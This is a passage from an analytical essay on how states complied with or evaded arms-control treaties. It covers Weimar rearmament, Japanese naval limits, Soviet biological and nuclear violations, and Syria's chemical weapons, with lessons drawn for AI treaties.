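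Allied inspectors worked in Germany and had no access to these bases. Johnson told the University of Notre Dame that almost every tank Germany had at the start of the Second World War came out of engineering work done in the Soviet Union.

In the early years, Germany's armed forces often acted without the cabinet's knowledge. At the Nuremberg trials, prosecutors read aloud from the table of contents of a German history of the navy from 1919 to 1939. One heading for 1920 to 1924 was "independent arming behind the back of the Reich Government and the legislative bodies" (trial transcript, PHDN 1945). Until the newspapers found out, much of the cheating was a failure of civilian control rather than a decision by the political leadership.

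### The exposure of December 1926

On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported that German officers were secretly obtaining munitions from Russia. *Vorwärts*, the newspaper of Germany's Social Democrats, followed six days later. According to a book extract on the blog Far Outliers (2024), dockers at Stettin had seen Russian shells arriving for the army and admitted taking extra pay to keep quiet. On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a leading Social Democrat, described the programme in parliament, where the law protected him from prosecution. *Secret Arming* (1926), a wire report in the Hawera Star, records that parliament then passed a vote of no confidence and the government resigned.

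Most of the domestic checks in Dodge and Hochberg's account had worked. Witnesses talked, newspapers printed the story, a legislator used his immunity, and the government fell. Yet the rearmament continued. The right-wing German National People's Party had voted against the government because it hoped for seats in the next cabinet, which it got in January 1927. The new cabinet began to bring the illegal programme under state control, and a later cabinet led by the Social Democrats continued to do so. Work in the Soviet Union paused briefly, then expanded with the approval of the foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, who had just won the Nobel Peace Prize.

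The Allies did not punish Germany either. They withdrew their inspectors on 31 January 1927 at Britain's request. Johnson writes that the inspectors judged their mission a failure in their final report, because Germany had never fully disarmed and had done everything it could to avoid doing so. Marshal Ferdinand Foch of France publicly announced that Germany had complied. Time magazine wrote that this was untrue and that Foch knew it, but argued that Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe. In July 1928 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the UK Parliament that the former Allies considered the result "on the whole satisfactory and adequate".

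Germany's violations of the arms limits were likely to be detected, but the foreign penalty for them was close to zero. The German Foreign Office knew that Allied governments were aware of most of them. It worried more that French and Belgian voters would read about the violations and press their governments to act.

### The courts and Carl von Ossietzky

In the German court cases about the secret rearmament, the defendants were the journalists who had reported it. Prosecutors relied on an espionage act of 1914 and a treason clause from the imperial era. The clause made it a crime to publish secrets that the government needed to keep from other states for the "good of the Reich".

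At first the chief prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, resisted using the clause this way. *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* (Tscheu, 2026) quotes his 1922 opinion that Germany's real interest lay in fulfilling the treaty as completely as possible. He thought prosecuting people who revealed illegal arms depots would do more damage than the revelations, because it would suggest the government had something to hide. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, over unpaid reparations. That August the supreme court sent the journalist Walter Oehme to prison for a year. The judges held that Versailles bound states but not their citizens, and that a citizen's highest duty was to the good of his own country.

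In March 1929 *Die Weltbühne*, a small but influential magazine edited by Carl von Ossietzky, published an article on aviation by Walter Kreiser. Kreiser wrote that a coastal flying division of the airline Lufthansa was really a disguised naval unit, and that a test department at a Berlin airfield was its army counterpart. Each had thirty to forty aircraft, some of which were at times abroad. At a closed trial in November 1931, a military expert confirmed under oath that both units were disguised. The supreme court treated this as proof of guilt, since the article had revealed a real secret, and sentenced Kreiser and Ossietzky to eighteen months in prison each.

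When Ossietzky's daughter tried to reopen his case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (1992), summarised the reasoning of the judges who convicted him in 1931. They had recognised no right to denounce a breach of international law in public. A citizen who wanted the law enforced had to go to the responsible German authorities, although in this case those authorities were breaking it. The daughter pointed to a German decree of July 1926 that made building military aircraft a crime punishable by up to three months in prison. She said the judges knew of the decree but never mentioned it. The BGH turned her down because a legal error, however serious, is not by itself a ground for reopening a German criminal case. It did not rule on whether the conviction had been right.

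Historians have usually blamed the treason cases against journalists on judges who disliked the republic and sided with the army against it. Tscheu disputes this, citing Mathias Hanten's analysis of the surviving records. He found that the supreme court convicted only eleven journalists of treason, most of whom had communist ties. Tscheu's own research shows that prosecutors dropped many cases because the Foreign Office asked them to. Until the last years of the republic, the judges largely followed the elected government's foreign policy. The Foreign Office did not want Ossietzky tried either, and at first refused to send an expert to court. But by then its influence was waning, and the judges preferred the army's opinion.

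Tscheu's account is worse for Dodge and Hochberg's argument than the older one. A healthier democracy could avoid the hostile judges of the older account, but deference to the government on military secrets is much more common, and a court with no political bias may also defer.

The advocates could reply that Weimar Germany lacked the rule of law over its armed forces. That is fair under the definition used here, because no independent body could make the government keep the treaty. But it would mean that elections, a free press and a supreme court are not enough to place a state in the lawful group. The United States would have to pass the same stricter test, by showing that its courts or legislature can stop a secret weapons programme that the government wants.

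### Hitler's open repudiation

Hitler told his cabinet within days of taking office that rearmament took priority over every other task. He too kept rearmament secret at first. Schuessler (1937), in *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919*, a secret book published by the navy's high command, explains what changed in 1933. Parliament could now only support rearmament, and the cabinet gave the war minister sweeping powers. The navy also stopped working with an outside body that had inspected its secret, illegal budget but had evidently not stopped the spending.

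In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had recovered its military freedom, and Germany stopped hiding its rearmament. Versailles gave Germany no right to withdraw, so this was an open breach of the treaty. Within two years of taking power, Hitler had tripled the size of the army, founded an air force and brought back conscription. In June 1935 Britain, a democracy with strong courts, helped to set aside the limits it was supposed to enforce by signing an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35% as large as Britain's, including submarines.

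The republic trained hundreds of specialists and built prototypes, whereas Hitler built a mass army. Parliament and the press may have kept the republic's violations small, but so may a lack of money and the army's fear that the Allies would use a serious breach as an excuse to occupy the whole country. The German record is not enough to separate these causes, but it fits a weaker version of the advocates' claim, that democratic institutions reduce the scale of cheating without preventing it.

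### Japan and the naval ratios

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total weight of each navy's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000 (three-fifths as much), and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a navy could build.

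Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, but Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, thought Japan should keep the treaty. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, he had seen American industry while serving at the embassy in Washington and believed the United States could outbuild Japan by far more than five to three. On this view, the treaty held back America more than Japan, so Japan's rivalry with America was a reason to stay in the treaty.

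The London treaty of 1930 tested whether the Japanese cabinet could impose such a judgement on its navy. The treaty banned building replacement battleships until the end of 1936 and capped the total cruiser, destroyer and submarine strength of the United States, Britain and Japan. The Japanese naval staff wanted 70% of American strength. Japan got nearly that overall, but only twelve heavy cruisers to America's eighteen. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the terms over the objections of the chief of the naval staff.

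Hamaguchi's opponents said he had broken the constitution, which gave the emperor supreme command of the armed forces. They argued that only the military staffs could advise the emperor on that command, so the cabinet had no right to overrule them on the size of the fleet. His government replied that the size of the forces was a matter for ministers. The government won, and Japan ratified the treaty in October 1930. A month later a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died of his wounds the following year.

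Civilian control then collapsed. Army officers occupied Manchuria in 1931 without their government's consent. In 1932 naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, who had tried to bring the military back under civilian authority. Over the next two years the navy minister forced out admirals who had supported the treaties. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

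Japan's constitution was the same in 1930 and 1934, and no court had ruled on the dispute. The outcome changed because opponents of the treaties had gained power, partly through assassination. This strongly supports the priority claim. The competition claim has weaker support, because Yamamoto's point about American factories was as true in 1934 as before. Anger at unequal status and a change in who controlled policy explain the timing better than any new military advantage from leaving.

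### A lawful exit

Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty by the procedure the treaty laid down. Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936 and required two years' notice to end it (copy held by the National Library of New Zealand). Japan therefore remained bound for two years after giving notice. Time wrote that the whole world had long expected the move. Several European democracies have used a similar clause to leave the landmine ban.

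The other navies had time to adjust, even though they had planned around the limits, as the R Street Institute points out, and a battleship takes years to design and build. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that let them raise its limits if an outside power exceeded them. In 1938 they raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, in November 1937. The ship broke no treaty, but Japan hid its size, so the other navies did not know what they had to match.

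### The overweight cruisers

Japan had also cheated while the treaty still bound it. Its *Myōkō*-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by roughly a tenth. It declared the later *Mogami* class at 8,500 tons, at least a thousand tons below the ships' actual weight. Italy, by then a dictatorship under Benito Mussolini, built *Zara*-class cruisers of well over 11,000 tons. The treaty provided no inspectors to weigh ships. The British got a close look at one of the Italian cruisers, the *Gorizia*, only because it needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936.

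R Street observes that AI has nothing like naval tonnage for inspectors to count. Even tonnage was easy to misstate by a tenth or more, as the cruisers show, and Japan and Italy both cheated on the weight of individual ships. A navy could hardly have hidden an extra battleship, though, and Japan kept to its total for capital ships until the treaty expired.

The democracies mostly kept their cruisers within the limit. Weapons and Warfare notes that France's first two treaty cruisers were virtually unprotected because the limit left so little weight for armour. The United States built its first treaty cruisers about 900 tons under the limit. It was less strict with two aircraft carriers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. The limit for each was 33,000 tons, but the Americans claimed another 3,000 through a generous reading of a clause on adding protection to existing ships.

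The record on cruisers divides much as the advocates would predict, partly because the United States had got most of what it wanted at Washington, including its margin over Japan, and so had little reason to cheat. France is the better test because it resented having the same allowance as Italy, faced Italy across the Mediterranean, and still accepted thinly protected ships while Italy built heavier ones. The French parliament voted the money for each ship in public, which made a large deception harder to hide even without a court ruling. Weimar Germany's parliament had the same power, but the country's ministers and most of its parties wanted the rearmament and paid for it through unofficial budgets.

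## The Soviet Union under the biological weapons ban and the nuclear treaties

The Soviet Union had no parliament that could refuse money for a secret weapon, and no court that could hear a complaint against the Politburo, the small committee that led the Communist Party and through it the country. Its rulers were further above the law than those of Weimar Germany. Yet they obeyed some arms treaties and broke others, sometimes under the same leader, so the lack of domestic law cannot fully explain the violations. The treaties also differed in how well each side could check on the other, and the one Moscow broke most completely, the ban on biological weapons, had no inspections.

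### How the ban lost its inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its biological weapons programme, though no treaty or court required it. Britain, which had already given up its own programme, wanted a treaty that would bind everyone, and its draft included on-site inspections and a ban on research. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme with Raymond Zilinskas, a biological weapons specialist. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg writes that Moscow opposed such a treaty until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with Washington. The two superpowers removed both the inspections and the ban on research.

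The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty therefore did very little to raise two terms in the compliance inequality, the chance of detection and the penalty from abroad.

Soviet leaders had decided to violate the ban before they signed it. At the end of 1971, the party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of a weapons programme that dated from 1928. When the government ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

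### A biochemist, a general and an inattentive Politburo

Competition is a poor explanation for when the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program, because the United States had just ended its own offensive program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the expansion to two men who had their own reasons for wanting it.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers, wanted money for molecular biology. The Soviet Union was far behind in the subject because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the accepted theory of inheritance. Ovchinnikov is reported to have said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not sure he did. Former weapons scientists agree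 that Ovchinnikov was their most influential backer. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological weapons programme, needed an answer to officers who thought it pointless for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal.

The Politburo gave military proposals little scrutiny. A senior planner on the General Staff later recalled that Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left them to his defence minister. Zilinskas therefore believes that the General Staff made the real decision, while Leitenberg thinks the Central Committee did. Russia keeps its records from the time secret, so historians cannot determine who is right.

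The purpose of the weapons is also unclear. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet military could have delivered them to the American mainland, which leaves Europe and China as the likely targets. In slides for a book talk at CISSM (2013), a research centre at his university, he raised the possibility that the military and its suppliers had let a weapons programme "run amok". If political priorities decided whether the Soviet Union obeyed the ban, as the priority claim predicts, the leadership seems to have adopted those of a small lobby without much thought.

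### A civilian cover

The expansion created Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health provided the programme with 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight were standby factories, which together could have begun making thousands of tons of material within a year of an order to prepare for war.

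Biopreparat had three levels of secrecy. The local population and most outsiders were told that an institute did civilian research, and about 15% of the work was civilian, to keep the story believable. Staff with some clearance were told that the institute was developing defences against a biological attack. Only a few people officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, one of the main institutes, 30 of the 4,200 staff knew.

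Many of the others must have guessed what the work was for. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, thought that only a child could have failed to understand its purpose. But people who guessed that they were working on weapons could still have been unaware that the work was illegal. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the convention had come into force but did not print its first two articles, which ban the weapons and require existing stocks to be destroyed. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the convention. The KGB, the security service, had two departments in every institute and controlled all communications.

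According to Leitenberg's slides, the Soviet government had no equivalent of the US Senate's committees on the armed forces and intelligence. Officers in one General Staff directorate, officials of the commission that ran the arms industry, and two or three Central Committee staff set the policy, and nobody else reviewed it. In another country, the academy of sciences might have raised doubts, but the Soviet Academy's leading biologists had asked for the programme and received money from it.

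### The supposed American programme

Soviet weapons scientists had to attend KGB briefings that justified their work by claiming that the United States was secretly doing the same. Some found the briefings crude, and the KGB never offered evidence. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services had enough information to know that the American programme had ended, but may not have passed it on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win support for new weapons.

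The US government had encouraged the suspicion. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of this until 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

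Historians disagree about whether the deception mattered. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, summarizing the 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports that the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Two years later, after interviewing former officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He also noted that the Central Committee papers he had obtained never mention it. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about what Brezhnev's advisers believed in 1971.

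If some Soviet leaders did believe in an American programme, cheating gave them, among other things, insurance against it. Inspectors with access to the former American laboratories could have reduced that fear. A Soviet delegation visited some of these laboratories in August 1972, but the health minister who led it complained that the tour was superficial. Neither government had any right to demand a more thorough tour.

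American oversight was also slow. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that CIA employees had secretly kept a small quantity of toxin for five years after Nixon ordered such stocks destroyed. The officials who should have supervised them did not know. This violation was tiny beside the Soviet programme, and elected legislators exposed it in a public hearing.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million east of the Ural Mountains. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They put up posters warning against uninspected meat and burned supplies at roadblocks, while police shot stray dogs. The military knew the real cause but hid it even from the city's health officials, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the health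 officials might have prevented some of the deaths if they had known the cause.

In 1988 two Soviet doctors toured the United States presenting the false account, with figures for 96 anthrax cases, all of which they attributed to infected animals and meat. Several American scientists who heard them found the account plausible but wanted more evidence. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some of them went to Sverdlovsk to look for it.

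Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the epidemic without the missing records. They used a list of the dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate families, the names on graves, and the notes of pathologists who had done the autopsies. They also interviewed survivors and relatives to find out where each patient had been in early April. Of the 66 patients for whom they could locate both home and workplace, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from a military microbiology facility to the edge of the city.

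Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes next to the facility that week, starting on Monday 2 April. Farther south, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, the most distant about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind blew along the line for most of that Monday but very rarely during the rest of the month. Contaminated meat could not explain why the cases lay along the path of one day's wind, and Meselson and his colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility.

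Western governments had suspected this since 1980 and had protested several times. But the convention gave them no right to send anyone to the city, and independent scientists could not get there for thirteen years, until the Soviet state had ended.

### Defectors and denials

The decisive information came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, who defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described the programme.

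Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, kept internal papers from the following months. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains translations. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling Western governments that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information with the Americans. This proposal was the nearest thing to an official challenge in these papers. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that an exchange would contradict Moscow's claims that it had never had such weapons. By 11 January the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, had withdrawn the wording. Two Central Committee staff members complained that he had "no right to disclose" anything on the subject.

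On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a letter about the programme. Hoffman finds the letter highly selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners. Leitenberg names only four people who supposedly knew everything: Gorbachev, Zaikov, Yazov and the head of the KGB. Gorbachev's knowledge depended on what the others chose to tell him, though the documents leave no doubt that he knew an illegal programme existed.

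Karpov also knew the truth. When Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, brought him the written reply to the Western protest, Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true". But he had no authority over the people who had written it. In August 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured the US secretary of state, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons." According to the text of his reply in the Meselson Archive, Shevardnadze added that his government was considering special legislation on the matter. A new law would not have constrained the leadership, since no Soviet court could have applied it to them.

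American and British leaders and diplomats raised the Soviet biological weapons programme with Gorbachev and Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. They did so privately, because they wanted other things from Gorbachev and feared weakening him further. As with Germany in the 1920s, the other parties had discovered a serious violation and were reluctant to punish it.

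### The admission of 1992

In 1992 the United States pressed Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, to admit the violation publicly. He banned the work by decree in April. In September a deputy foreign minister acknowledged that prohibited activities had continued until March 1992, as The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reported.

Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officials who had run the programme but left them in their posts. Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its military laboratories, then argued over the terms until the talks collapsed in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and Russian officials had gone back to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

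Leitenberg thinks that Yeltsin was either never serious about the ban or incompetent. The first explanation fits the priority claim, since a leader who does not care about a rule will not enforce it. The second fits less well, because the army would then have defied what Yeltsin wanted. The result for a treaty partner is much the same either way. A president's signature gives less assurance if his generals can ignore it, and Russia had no independent body that could force them to obey.

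### Nuclear treaties that relied on satellites

Missiles were harder to hide than biological weapons. In 1972, a few weeks after signing the biological weapons ban, the Soviet Union signed two nuclear agreements with the United States. The interim agreement, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, capped the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against them.

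Neither agreement provided for inspections, because Soviet negotiators thought inspectors would spy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that each side instead relied on its own satellites and other intelligence. Satellites could spot a missile silo because it takes months to build and is visible from above. Baker finds that neither country is widely thought to have tried to keep far more strategic weapons than a ratified treaty allowed. The monitoring is therefore largely untested, he adds, and nobody knows whether it would have caught a determined attempt.

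The United States and the Soviet Union had many smaller disputes, especially over SALT II, which they signed in 1979. The US Senate never approved it, but both governments said they would respect its limits. President Ronald Reagan's administration accused Moscow of violations and in November 1986 openly and deliberately exceeded one of the limits by putting cruise missiles on another bomber. American courts had no role because the limit was only a political commitment.

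#### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The clearest Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty was a radar about ten storeys high near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside could help to direct a nationwide missile defence. An American satellite spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, construction had already been under way for several years.

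Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but Katayev privately acknowledged in a note of December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, that it "indeed contradicts" the treaty because of the direction it faced. Soviet negotiators also tried to trade it for American radars in Greenland and England, which Moscow considered illegal and Washington defended as permitted modernisation. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that by July 1988 they had dropped that condition and offered to dismantle the radar, while still denying a violation.

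Gorbachev wanted a new treaty on long-range weapons, but the United States refused to conclude one until the radar came down. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), a blog by arms control specialists, Shevardnadze told Baker in September 1989 that the station was an early-warning radar and that the Soviet Union had put it inland for convenience and to save money. A month later he called the station "an open violation" in a speech reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

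Shevardnadze said in the same speech that Soviet policy was to acknowledge mistakes rather than conceal them. Ten months later he denied to Baker in person that the biological programme existed. The United States had photographs of the radar and had made its removal a condition of a treaty that Moscow wanted. Its evidence of the biological programme was a defector's testimony, and it had set no comparable condition for ending that programme.

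### Inspectors at the missile factories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides told each other where their missiles were. Inspectors checked the declared sites, watched the missiles being destroyed, and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country.

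Gorbachev had accepted far more intrusive inspections than any earlier Soviet leader. The American government had long demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, but it backed away once it looked as if Moscow might agree. It did not want Soviet inspectors in American defence plants and intelligence sites. The final treaty limited inspections to declared locations and left the search for hidden ones to satellites and spies.

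Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles by the end of May 1991, with American inspectors watching, while the United States had destroyed 846. The Soviet Union lacked the rule of law, yet it gave up more than twice as many weapons, contrary to Dodge and Hochberg's expectation that an arms agreement with such a state would restrain only the lawful side.

### Russia and the end of the treaties

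The INF Treaty provided for inspections only until 2001, thirteen years after it came into force, but its missile ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence officials said Russia had disguised the tests by firing the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over shorter distances from a mobile one. Together, they said, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was below 500 kilometres.

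This is the only allegation of serious, secret cheating that Baker found under the three main nuclear treaties with extensive inspections. He tentatively considers American monitoring adequate because it found the missile. It is uncertain whether inspections would have prevented the violation, since inspectors could visit only declared sites and Russia could have developed the missile elsewhere.

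The main penalty was the end of the treaty. The United States gave six months' notice, left in August 2019, and tested its own ground-launched cruise missile within three weeks. The threat of ending a treaty deters cheating only if the cheater wants to keep the treaty, and Russia may not have wanted to. Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, had complained since 2007 that it bound Russia but not neighbours such as China, which were free to build the same missiles.

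New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. It came into force in 2011 with regular inspections and exchanges of data. Inspections paused during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them. The United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect the numerical limits, but the United States responded to the suspension by cancelling Russian inspectors' visas.

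Russia suspended New START openly instead of withdrawing from it. The treaty let a party withdraw on three months' notice but had no provision for suspending it while remaining a member, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia stopped complying with the treaty's verification measures but promised to keep to its limits on nuclear weapons, though the United States could no longer check that it did.

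New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments had not turned the offer into an agreement. Any limit on the size of the two largest nuclear arsenals is now voluntary, and each country has to judge the other's compliance from satellites and espionage.

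In the same years, the United States left its agreements lawfully. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, because he wanted to build missile defences. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued him for leaving without the consent of Congress, but a federal judge dismissed the case. The United States also ended negotiations on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets. The two governments therefore left the nuclear limits in different ways, much as the advocates would expect, but American courts did not keep the United States in them.

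### Why Moscow kept some limits and broke others

Four factors could explain why the biological record differs from the nuclear one: inspection, the weapons' military value, a change of leader, and how easy the weapons were to hide. The history also suggests a fifth factor, whether the other side was giving up anything in return.

| Limit | Could satellites see the weapons? | On-site inspection | Did the US give up something in return? | Serious breach by Moscow |
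|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1975–1992 | Hardly | No | No, it had already disarmed | Yes, throughout |
| SALT I launchers | Yes | No | Yes | None known |
| ABM Treaty, to 1991 | Yes | No | Yes | One radar, later dismantled |
| INF missiles, 1988–2001 | Partly | Yes | Yes | None known |
| INF missiles, 2001–2019 | Partly | No | Yes, but China was not bound | 9M729 |
| New START, 2011–2026 | Partly | Until 2020 | Yes | Open suspension |

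A change of leader is not enough to secure compliance. Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty and agreed to tear down the radar, but he protected the biological programme. He was probably necessary for the INF Treaty, since his predecessors had refused inspections for decades. By 1990 his hold on the armed forces was weaker, with the economy failing and several republics demanding independence, so he may have been unable to do for biological weapons what he had done for missiles three years earlier.

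Military value explains even less if it means usefulness in war. Moscow destroyed modern missiles that its generals prized and later agreed to give up tens of thousands of tanks, but it kept biological weapons that historians have found no clear plan for using. The record makes more sense if Soviet leaders cared about what they got in exchange. The Soviet Union destroyed its missiles in return for the removal of American ones in West Germany that could reach its territory within minutes. Ending the biological programme would have removed no American weapons, because Nixon had already given them up. His decision may have been right for other reasons, but it left later negotiators with nothing to trade.

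There is some direct evidence that inspection mattered. According to the CISSM slides, the Politburo began discussing what to do about the biological programme in November 1986 because a planned chemical weapons treaty might bring foreign inspectors onto Soviet sites. The legal ban had been in force for eleven years without prompting such a discussion. The Politburo planned to destroy the stockpiles and filling lines, which inspectors might find, but to continue the research, which would preserve the knowledge needed to start again. The military delayed even the destruction into 1990.

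Moscow kept to SALT I without on-site inspection, so inspection cannot be the only thing that mattered. Satellites could count missile silos but could not tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine plant. The comparison's main weakness is that governments accepted inspection for large objects that were already hard to hide and omitted it for the weapons that were easiest to hide. The Soviet record therefore cannot show whether inspectors made the difference or whether it was having something visible to inspect. This matters for AI models, which are easier to hide than missiles.

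Western experts visited some Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts lied to them, but they left more suspicious than before, which suggests that inspectors can learn something even where the forbidden work resembles legitimate research. However, they knew where to look from Pasechnik's account. A better test would need inspectors with lasting legal access to a country that had the motive and the means to hide a weapons programme.

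## Syria's chemical weapons and Iran's nuclear limits

Syria and Iran each gave international inspectors years of legal access, which the Soviet Union never did for its biological weapons. No court in either country could overrule the leadership. President Bashar al-Assad of Syria surrendered a large chemical arsenal, but he hid part of his programme and went on using gas. Iran kept to the strict limits in its nuclear deal for more than three years, including a year after the United States abandoned the deal, and then openly exceeded them.

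### Disarmament under threat of air strikes

In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, puts the death toll at about 1,400. President Barack Obama threatened to bomb Syria in response. Britain's parliament had refused to take part and the US Congress looked likely to refuse too, but Assad agreed to disarm before Congress had decided. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), the United States and Russia, his main ally, both pressed him to disarm, and he joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September to avoid the strikes.

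The convention bans making, owning and using chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members comply. No Syrian court could have forced Assad to give up his chemical weapons programme, but Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships carried most of them away for destruction abroad in 2014, during its civil war. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), all the chemicals that left the country have been destroyed, and inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

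### The gaps in Syria's declaration

The OPCW's certificates covered only what Syria had declared. Al-Bab (2025), a blog on Arab politics, notes that many people on social media took them to mean Syria had no chemical weapons left, although Assad's government later admitted that its first declaration was incomplete.

From 2014, a team of OPCW specialists compared Syria's declaration with samples, documents and interviews. At one military research centre, they found traces of nerve-agent chemicals that Syria could not adequately explain. The team raised 26 issues, of which seven had been settled by May 2026. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might have hidden or that nobody had verified.

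Meanwhile, government forces began dropping chlorine on rebel areas in 2014. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical. The convention forbids its use as a weapon but lets states own it for purposes such as water treatment, so removing the declared stockpile could not have prevented these attacks. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the government, partly because the sarin's chemistry matched an ingredient from the stockpile Syria had declared. OPCW investigators later blamed the government for three attacks in March 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018. Assad's government denied responsibility for all of these attacks.

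Other states did little to punish Syria. The United States launched air strikes after Khan Shaykhun and again after Douma. In November 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint team's work, and the OPCW's members responded the next year by giving the organisation its own power to identify attackers. In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, identify the facilities behind the March 2017 attacks and resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did none of this, and in 2021 the members suspended its voting rights, a penalty no member had faced before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

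In terms of the compliance inequality, inspectors made it very likely that other states would discover a false declaration. But the expected penalty was still small for a government that was fighting to survive and could use gas to drive rebels out of a town. The strikes of 2017 and 2018 were brief and did not threaten Assad's hold on power, whereas an American campaign in 2013 might have.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

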